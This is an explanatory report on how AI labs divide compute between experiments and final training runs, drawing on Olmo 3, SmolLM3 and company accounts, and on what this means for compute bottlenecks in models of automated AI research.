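# How AI labs divide their compute between research experiments and final training runs

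## What AI labs use compute for

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Companies that build large AI models spend heavily on it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips, models and spending. People usually divide compute into training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users' questions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, argue that this division leaves out most of what happens on the training side.

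Before the final training run that produces a released model, an AI lab spends a long time trying out ideas, generating data and training models that it never releases. Development compute covers both this work and the final run, and company accounts list it as research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch AI estimated that final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. The split affects how much AI research could speed up if AI systems did the work, and whether laws aimed at very large training runs cover most of the compute that goes into a model.

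### From an idea to a released model

To find out whether a different mix of training texts would make a model better at mathematics, a researcher trains a small model on the new mix and an otherwise identical one on the old mix, then compares their scores. Engineers call such a test an ablation. Reasoning alone can't settle the question. For instance, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it built the small open model SmolLM3, warns that adding scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text.

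Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 45 billion tokens of text (words or pieces of words). It took eight Nvidia H100 chips about a day and a half, or some 290 chip-hours. SmolLM3's main training run took 276,480 chip-hours, about a thousand times as many, so a lab can test many ideas that turn out to be wrong for a small fraction of the compute in a main run.

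In Hugging Face's experience, small trials reliably show which changes will hurt a large model, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. A promising idea therefore has to pass further tests, each with a larger model or more text and closer to the planned run. Hugging Face also ran tests on the full 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the 11 trillion in the main run. The developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, could not run full-size trials of every idea, so they tried some on a 3-billion-parameter model. Even after its tests, Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem it had not foreseen.

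Labs also do practice runs, called derisking runs, before their largest training runs. These can be large themselves. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote a member of the OpenAI team behind that model, who recalled "a number of very large de-risking runs."

Labs also use existing models to generate synthetic training data for the next model, such as practice problems and worked answers. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate data for Olmo 3, its family of open models, and to filter out problems that were too easy to teach the model anything.

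The final training run comes next and is mostly pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, engineers train the model on example answers and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct solutions. Denain and Wu count both pretraining and post-training as part of the final run. After release, the model uses compute for inference.

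Training can include inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates huge numbers of attempted solutions, which is technically the same process as answering customers. Generating these solutions took 87% of the energy used to post-train the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. This inference still counts as development because its purpose is to make the model.

### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

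Researchers usually give the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single sum or multiplication. Engineers more often count chip-hours, one chip working for one hour, and accountants count what those hours cost. Converting between these units takes one more number, utilization, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job actually achieves. Denain and Wu use this formula:

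cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilization, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 15% utilization, the same run costs about $37 million.

Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs crash and chips sit idle while people debug or decide what to try next. As Denain and Wu point out, final runs therefore make up a smaller share of a lab's compute when it is measured in dollars than when it is measured in operations. If final runs took a tenth of a lab's chip-hours but used each hour twice as well as everything else, they would account for 18% of its FLOP. Morrison and colleagues cite the same difference in utilization but conclude that the gap between experiments and final runs would widen in FLOP,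 when it would actually narrow.

### Why the tests can cost more than the run

If each trial uses a thousandth of the main run's compute, a lab has to run more than a thousand trials before they use more than the main run. The Olmo 3 records show how that happens. They list the chip-hours for every stage except synthetic data generation, which is left out because it ran on a different kind of chip.

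| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (chip-hours) | Experiments and failed runs (chip-hours) | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Training on example answers | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |
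| All stages | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% |

Mid-training is a short phase on carefully chosen text after the bulk of pretraining. For Olmo 3, finding the right mid-training recipe took 39 times as much compute as the final version, and more chip-hours than the final runs of all the models in the family combined. Each added training stage needs its own round of trials because it has its own settings and data choices. Morrison and colleagues count at least six such rounds for Olmo 3, compared with one for a developer that only pretrains.

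Experiments do not always use more compute than the final run. Hugging Face's ablations, restart and debugging for SmolLM3 took 161,280 chip-hours, a little over half as many as the main run. That count covers pretraining and mid-training but excludes post-training, where Olmo 3's trials were concentrated. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that 813 development runs for an earlier set of Allen Institute models used 680,000 of 1.65 million chip-hours, or 41%. All of these models, including Olmo 3, are small by the standards of OpenAI or Google. They can show how experiments come to use more compute than the final run, but they don't establish how much a large lab uses for experiments.

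### Three fractions that look alike

The best-supported claim is that final training runs of released models took a minority of development compute at the few companies where outsiders have been able to estimate it. People often repeat this as the different, stronger claim that most compute goes to experiments. OpenAI's 2024 figures illustrate the difference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute, including roughly $0.5 billion on final runs, and another $1.8 billion on inference.

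| Fraction | OpenAI, 2024 | What it takes to work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs as a share of development compute | about 10% | development spending, cost of final runs |
| Final runs as a share of all compute | about 7% | the same, plus inference spending |
| Experiments as a share of all compute | at most about 66% | a separate figure for experiments |

The 66% is an upper limit because it includes all compute spending outside the final training runs and inference. That $4.5 billion also covers synthetic data, failed runs and models that OpenAI never released. Experiments took more than half of OpenAI's total compute only if they made up at least three quarters of the $4.5 billion. They may well have, but no published figures show whether they did.

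Epoch AI has used both wordings. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* has the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", a claim that depends on the bottom row of the table. A later Epoch AI note limited the claim to R&D compute and compared "research and experiments" with final runs. That version is much closer to what the figures can support.

Financial accounts are most useful for the top row. A company that goes public reports its development spending, and outsiders can estimate the final runs from what is known about the released models. They have no similar evidence for experiments. Press reports did split OpenAI's 2024 compute spending into "training" and "research", but nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two, so Epoch AI added them together.

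Experiments' share of all compute also depends on how many customers a lab has. If OpenAI had spent $5 billion on inference in 2024 instead of $1.8 billion, the ceiling on that share would have dropped from 66% to 45%, even with no change in its research. Final runs can also shrink independently, as Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

Specialists also confuse development's size relative to final training with its share of the total. In the 2025 study of the earlier Allen Institute models, development had about half the environmental impact of final training, or a third of the two combined. The Olmo 3 paper, which has the same lead author, misstates this as about half of total compute. Measured in chip-hours, development's share rose from 41% to 82%, so the error makes the increase look smaller than it was.

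### The $5.6 million model

The best-known confusion of this kind concerns DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model performed about as well as the leading American models of the time, and its cost was widely quoted as $5.6 million. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) calculates that figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of those hours and post-training for only 5,000. The company immediately added that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." Its cost table also has no line for the separate reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek transferred into V3 during post-training.

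The $5.6 million is thus the price of a final run, as DeepSeek said, but writers often omit this qualification. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, compares the figure with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4 as evidence of better cost-efficiency, without mentioning that it covers only the final run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's final run at $40 million in hardware and energy, and the hardware for its whole development at $90 million. Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the $90 million would therefore compare one run with an entire project.

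To estimate the cost of the whole project from the $40 million figure, Cottier and colleagues had to assume a ratio of total development compute to final-run compute. They used a range of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, which means they expected the final run to take between 25% and 83% of the compute behind a model, with a median of about 45%.

Little evidence was available for the estimate. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14% to the compute of its main run, which sets a lower limit. Meta's team put the total cost of OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, about 63% of the compute went to smaller models. An estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole was one unit of compute for experimentation for every two for training. The upper limit of 4 reflects a judgment that a lab might need several large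 experiments before it commits to a final training run.

If final runs used a tenth of development compute, the ratio would be 10, far outside that range. But the two numbers are not quite comparable, because Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute behind a single model, while OpenAI's development spending also covers basic research and unreleased models. Olmo 3 is a fairer test because its records cover one project, and its ratio was 5.6 even excluding synthetic data. The 2024 assumption looks too low for a model with a long post-training pipeline, which GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM did not have.

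### Trading researchers against chips

A lab could run fewer tests and hire more people to decide which tests are worth running. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If chips became 1% more expensive relative to researchers, and labs responded by using 2% more researchers per chip, the elasticity would be 2.

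If researchers and chips can replace each other freely, the elasticity is infinite, and enough researchers could make up for having no chips at all. If each is useless without the other, like left and right shoes, the elasticity is zero, and a lab with enough researchers to keep its chips busy would gain nothing from hiring more. Where AI research falls between these extremes is disputed, and it determines whether automated researchers would soon hit a compute bottleneck, with more ideas than they have chips to test.

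Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that labs need researchers to come up with experiments worth running and chips to find out which of their ideas are good. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. This gives an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, between the extremes of no substitution and perfect substitution. Under the formula, ten times the labor with the same chips yields about 3.5 times the progress, and a lab that lost half its compute could make up for it with 76% more labor.

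## What company accounts and disclosures show

Formulas like Greenblatt's use development compute as an input, and outsiders know that figure for only a few companies, from leaked accounts and stock-market filings. Figures for final runs are even harder to find. OpenAI has published neither its development spending nor the cost of its final runs, so Epoch AI took the development spending from press reports and calculated the cost of the final runs.

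### OpenAI's $5 billion

*The Information* and *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion of research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion may be only part of a larger outlay. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of development compute.

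The doubling is a guess, but final runs would be a small share of development compute under other assumptions too. A four-year schedule would bring development compute to $7 billion, and final runs costing $0.5 billion would be 7% of that. If some of the $1 billion was for compute that OpenAI used in 2023, doubling overstates the 2024 figure. Without any adjustment, the total is $4 billion, and the same final runs would be 12.5% of it.

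Epoch AI got the $0.5 billion by adding up the cost of the final runs of models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The window starts a quarter late because models come out some time after the company pays to train them. Most of the money went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips that trained GPT-4.5, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, than about its FLOP. It therefore estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the price of a chip-hour.

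| GPT-4.5's final run | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

Even the highest cost in the table, $1.19 billion, is only 24% of $5 billion, and the run is very unlikely to have cost that much. All three inputs would have to be at their high values, and Epoch AI set each high value so that the input had a 10% chance of exceeding it. If the three inputs are independent and log-normally distributed, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million.

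The other models were much cheaper. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the video generator Sora Turbo at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. It assumed that reasoning models such as o1 and o3 took 1% to 30% of the compute of the models they were built on. Assuming the midpoints of these ranges, 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the models other than GPT-4.5 cost about $90 million. Adding GPT-4.5 brings the total to $480 million, or 9.6% of development compute. With every range at its high end and chips at $3 an hour, final runs would cost about $2 billion, or 39%.

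### Weak points in the method

Epoch AI compares what OpenAI paid for development with what its final runs would have cost at an assumed market price. If OpenAI paid more than that price, the estimate understates the share that went to final runs. There is some sign that it did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, which implies about 1.9 billion chip-hours over 2024 if growth was steady. Dividing OpenAI's $6.8 billion of compute spending by those hours gives about $3.60 an hour, well above the $2.12 midpoint. At that price, GPT-4.5's run would have cost around $670 million, or 13% of development compute. The capacity figures are rough, and the spending may include more than chip rental, but the true share could easily be nearer 15% than 10%.

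The $4.5 billion remainder also includes any final run that OpenAI finished late in 2024 for a model released after March 2025. The estimate treats such a run as an experiment because Epoch AI allowed for a gap of only one quarter between the end of a run and the model's release. GPT-4.5's gap was longer, since its run probably ended in September 2024 and the model came out the following February. One missed run the size of GPT-4.5's would raise the share of final runs from 10% to about 17%, and it would take five to reach half.

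Even with full records, someone would have to decide which compute belongs to a final run. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. If it should, some compute now counted under unreleased models or synthetic data would count toward the final run instead.

The spending figures are partly forecasts, because they come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, before the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue that year and lost a lot of money, which is consistent with compute spending of around $6 billion. This supports the total, but gives much weaker support for the split between training, research and inference, which the 10% depends on.

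Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and the $1.8 billion presumably excludes that inference. If Microsoft spent as much on inference as OpenAI did, which is probably an overestimate, the maximum share of all compute that could have gone to experiments would fall from 66% to 52%.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses stated how much they had spent on development compute. Denain and Wu compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the companies' published models. They estimated that final training runs made up 22.6% of development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

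They again used a one-quarter lag between spending and model releases. They matched MiniMax's $141 million of spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released during 2025, and Z.ai's $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released between October 2024 and September 2025. They then converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the cost formula given earlier, using the speed of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

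Since nobody outside the companies knows the utilization or the price, Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Each time, they applied one utilization and one price to all the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens the range of results, because an overestimate for one model can't cancel out an underestimate for another.

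The article is inconsistent about one of these ranges, the utilization for reinforcement learning, which uses chips inefficiently. The main text gives 5% to 20% and the appendix gives 1% to 10%, and it is unclear which produced the published shares. The midpoint of the appendix's range is about a third of the main text's, so using it would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of a typical model's FLOP, switching from the main text's range to the appendix's would raise the cost of final runs by about 45%. Z.ai's share would rise from 12% to 18% and MiniMax's from 23% to 33%, both still below half.

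MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that its training cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They thought this was reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. They also describe the $18 million as about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs, although it is more than half of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, which is too low because the development total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Still, the gap between MiniMax and Z.ai comes largely from a guess about one video model, so it is weak evidence on whether followers can skip experiments.

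The development totals also look too low. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending lists $142 million of development compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu's $141 million is supposed to cover those nine months and the quarter before them. If that earlier quarter cost as much as the average of the next three, the total would be $189 million and MiniMax's final-run share would be 17%. Z.ai's $216 million covers only computing services bought from other companies, but Z.ai also uses some of its own hardware. Both corrections would probably make final runs a smaller part of development compute.

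Measuring in FLOP instead of dollars raises final runs' share, because experiments use chips less efficiently. For final runs to make up half of OpenAI's development FLOP, they would have needed about nine times as much computation per dollar as everything else. That is implausible, because final runs probably reach only 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed. For MiniMax, the factor would be 3.4, which is more plausible. The finding that final runs take a minority of development compute is therefore well supported in dollars for all three companies, but in FLOP it is better supported for OpenAI and Z.ai than for MiniMax.

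### A smaller run in a larger budget

There is no comparable estimate of OpenAI's final runs for later years, but their share of its development compute may have fallen. GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on development compute was rising, to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The explanation is post-training. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason that gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. But the new methods needed a lot of testing, especially on large models.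 OpenAI was short of time and experiment compute, so it applied them to a smaller model. The final run cost less partly because OpenAI ran more trials beforehand.

A run that cost as much as GPT-4.5's would have been about 4% of a $9 billion budget, compared with 8% of the 2024 budget. OpenAI released other models in 2025, so the share for all final runs could have been higher, but those runs would have had to cost $900 million in total to keep it at 10%. Epoch AI also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because once post-training is a large part of a run, tripling it nearly triples the size of the whole run. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

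### Inference catches up

The accounts are more informative about the balance between development and inference.

| Company and period | Development compute | Inference compute | Development's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
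| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's 2025 row is based on Epoch AI's statements that the company divided its compute roughly evenly that year and that its 2026 budget of $50 billion is about triple the 2025 one. That puts the 2025 total near $17 billion. As a loose check, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, uses press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts to put the company's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

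Most of OpenAI's compute could have gone to experiments in 2024, but probably did not in 2025, when development used about half of the total and final runs took some of that half. Final runs' share of development compute may not have changed.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looks more like OpenAI in 2024, but the two companies' figures in the table are not fully comparable. Anthropic pays for the compute behind its sales through cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), while OpenAI did not before 2026. If Microsoft's inference on OpenAI's models matched OpenAI's own in 2024, development would have been 58% of the combined total, close to Anthropic's 60% in 2025.

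Anthropic's split is also partly inferred. Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion from a report in *The Information* on what the company spent to train its models. It calculated the $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means every dollar of revenue cost 60 cents to deliver. Some of that cost may have been for things other than inference, such as customer support. The figures were also projections that Anthropic considered optimistic. They imply an upper limit of somewhat under 60% on experiments' share of Anthropic's compute, but they don't include a separate figure for final runs.

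### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, appeared on October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. These figures are consistent with the $6.8 billion in press reports for all of 2025, which would leave about $4.5 billion for the second half of that year. Spending would then have roughly doubled every six months.

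The filing's compute figures combine development and inference, but Anthropic's revenue limits the possible split. Revenue grew from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. At 60 cents of inference per dollar of revenue, inference would have cost about $0.7 billion in the first period, or 30% of compute spending. In the second, it would have cost $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. Inference costs must therefore have fallen relative to revenue, or the 60 cents always included substantial other costs.

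Development was more than half of Anthropic's compute in early 2026 only if inference cost less than about 27 cents per dollar of revenue. That is possible for a company whose revenue was growing this quickly, but if the 60-cent figure for 2025 was right, the cost would have had to fall by more than half. Compute costs continued to fall relative to revenue as the year went on. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports $5.6 billion of compute costs against $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter, which lowers the threshold to 24 cents.

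Later totals are larger but no more detailed. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. The 2024 split is a poor guide to 2026 after such growth, but the totals don't show which part of the budget grew. Inference may not keep gaining. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses a shift back from inference to training as AI systems begin to improve themselves.

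### One week inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

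For the week of July 13 to 20, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its AI R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These percentages classify compute by who does the work and what it is for. A final training run could fall into almost any of those categories, so the percentages don't show how much compute went to final runs or to experiments. The two categories may also overlap, since AI agents can do safety research. A single week is also a poor sample, because a lab's compute use can change greatly within a month as large training runs start and end.

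The 12% does point to a problem for future estimates. When an AI agent designs and runs experiments, its own computation is inference, because the agent is a finished model in use, but its purpose is development. How companies classify this computation could soon matter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. If one lab counts its agents' computation as inference and another counts it as research, their development shares will differ even if they use their chips in the same way.

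Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from within the company, which could eventually settle some of this, but access alone won't make the numbers public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

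## Does experiment compute limit automated AI research?

Automation can give an AI lab far more researchers without giving it more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI systems can do expert research with the same compute that today's systems need to run. Such companies now employ thousands. If the AI researchers kept improving the software behind their successors, progress could accelerate without new chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. But if research consists largely of running experiments, a million researchers who share the same chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

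### Spending now and labor later

This objection concerns what happens after labor becomes very cheap, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. OpenAI's 2024 split doesn't measure that elasticity, though it may seem to support the objection. About 90% of the company's development compute went to something other than final runs, but that figure compares two uses of compute, not compute with researchers. Even a perfect record of what a lab spends on chips and staff would show only how much each matters now.

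A standard formula from economics shows the difference. With labor and compute both set to 1 at today's levels, and σ as the elasticity:

progress = (0.55 × labor^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. His Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, measures labor by speed, so ten times the labor means staff who do everything ten times as fast. Ten times as many people would achieve less because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

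| Elasticity | Progress with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | about 380 | no limit |

Compute is the same in every row of the table. A lab in any of the four rows could be spending 55% of its research budget on labor and 45% on compute, so one year of its accounts isn't enough to determine which row it is in.

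AI researchers also need chips to run on. Suppose a lab gave them half its experiment chips and got 1,000 times the labor in return. At an elasticity of 1, research would still go 33 times as fast. At 0.5, it would go only 1.1 times as fast, because losing half the experiments would cancel almost all of the gain.

### Evidence from four labs

Economists can estimate an elasticity from how firms respond when prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job postings, and chip rental prices and training compute from Epoch AI. They then fitted this equation, with a separate constant for each company:

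ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's "frontier experiments" version counts experiments near the scale of a frontier training run, because a lab's experiments may have to grow with its largest models. Adding training compute to the equation changed the elasticity to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements. The result reverses because the price of an operation fell while the price of a near-frontier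 experiment rose, even relative to wages.

The difference matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu write the speed of algorithmic progress as A^φ × F^λ, up to a constant. A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If φ is above 1, each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. With compute fixed, an explosion requires:

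- φ + λ > 1 if the elasticity is above 1;
- φ + 0.55λ > 1 if it is exactly 1, using Greenblatt's weight for labor;
- φ > 1 if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because it would mean human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

Neither version can settle the question, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the frontier experiments version, this assumption puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so research compute drops out, leaving a relationship between headcount, wages, chip prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

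The ratio of research compute to training compute may well have changed. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14% to the compute of the main run, while in 2024 OpenAI's remaining compute was about nine times what its final runs used. Those figures don't cover the same activities, but if research compute grew faster than training compute, the baseline estimate of 2.58 is too low. But labs also bought more compute because larger models worked better, regardless of what researchers cost, and this could make 2.58 too high.

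### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The case for small experiments is that better researchers need less compute to learn the same thing, because they can choose more promising ideas, design cleaner tests and predict from small models what will work in large ones. Chan and colleagues, including Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and could plausibly find better ways to do it. In some settings, AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

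Whitfill and Wu's equations show why it matters whether labs keep getting better at learning from small experiments. If a lab can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, it can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. If that advantage stays fixed, compute remains a bottleneck, because the number of experiments the lab can run still stops growing when its supply of chips does. But if AI researchers keep finding ways to learn from smaller tests, extra labor substitutes for extra compute.

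The opposing argument is that some ideas prove valuable only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a major concern and the benefit was easy to miss. A lab that relied on small trials could have discarded it, but it later became important in large models such as Google's PaLM.

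According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a handful of changes that work better at larger scales could explain much of the measured gain in training efficiency. If so, past progress depended on growing training runs, and a lab with a fixed supply of chips shouldn't expect progress to continue at the same rate. But Epoch AI adds that most software progress might also come from better data, and it is less clear that labs need large runs to find better data.

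Hugging Face's experience with SmolLM3 falls between the two cases. Small trials saved compute by ruling out bad changes, but Hugging Face still had to test the good ones at a larger scale. A lab can also make the final model smaller, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

### Experiments in takeoff models

Mathematical models of how fast AI would improve itself treat experiment compute in different ways, and some leave it out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include it as one of the inputs to better algorithms, next to human labor, AI capabilities and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. In their model, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

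(effect of algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of capabilities on new discoveries × effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. Experiment compute doesn't appear in the condition, but a shortage of it would weaken the effect of capabilities on discoveries as AI improved. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more labor initially raises progress by 0.55%, but by only 0.11% after labor has grown tenfold.

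Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. A shortage of experiments could stop that figure from reaching 15%, or push it back down afterwards. To learn whether it would, they ask labs to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and the inference compute used for research.

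*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Many earlier models, including one from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, measure research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much it can produce on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires the return on each to exceed 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research more than doubles what that improvement allows. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

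He leaves experiments out because his model is about when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and he leaves the division of chips between roles to later research. The 49% therefore applies to a world in which experiments never run short. The omission matters because the efficiency return is close to 1. If a fixed supply of experiments entered with Greenblatt's weight of 0.45, and Tadepalli's other estimates stayed the same, both returns would shrink to 55% of their current values, and the efficiency return would be 0.59, too low for an explosion.

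Chan and colleagues cite similar estimates from another study, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for returns to research effort after full automation. The same adjustment would reduce these to between 0.66 and 1.05. With compute fixed, an elasticity of substitution of 1 between experiments and labor could therefore be enough to prevent an explosion, even though the two wouldn't be perfect complements.

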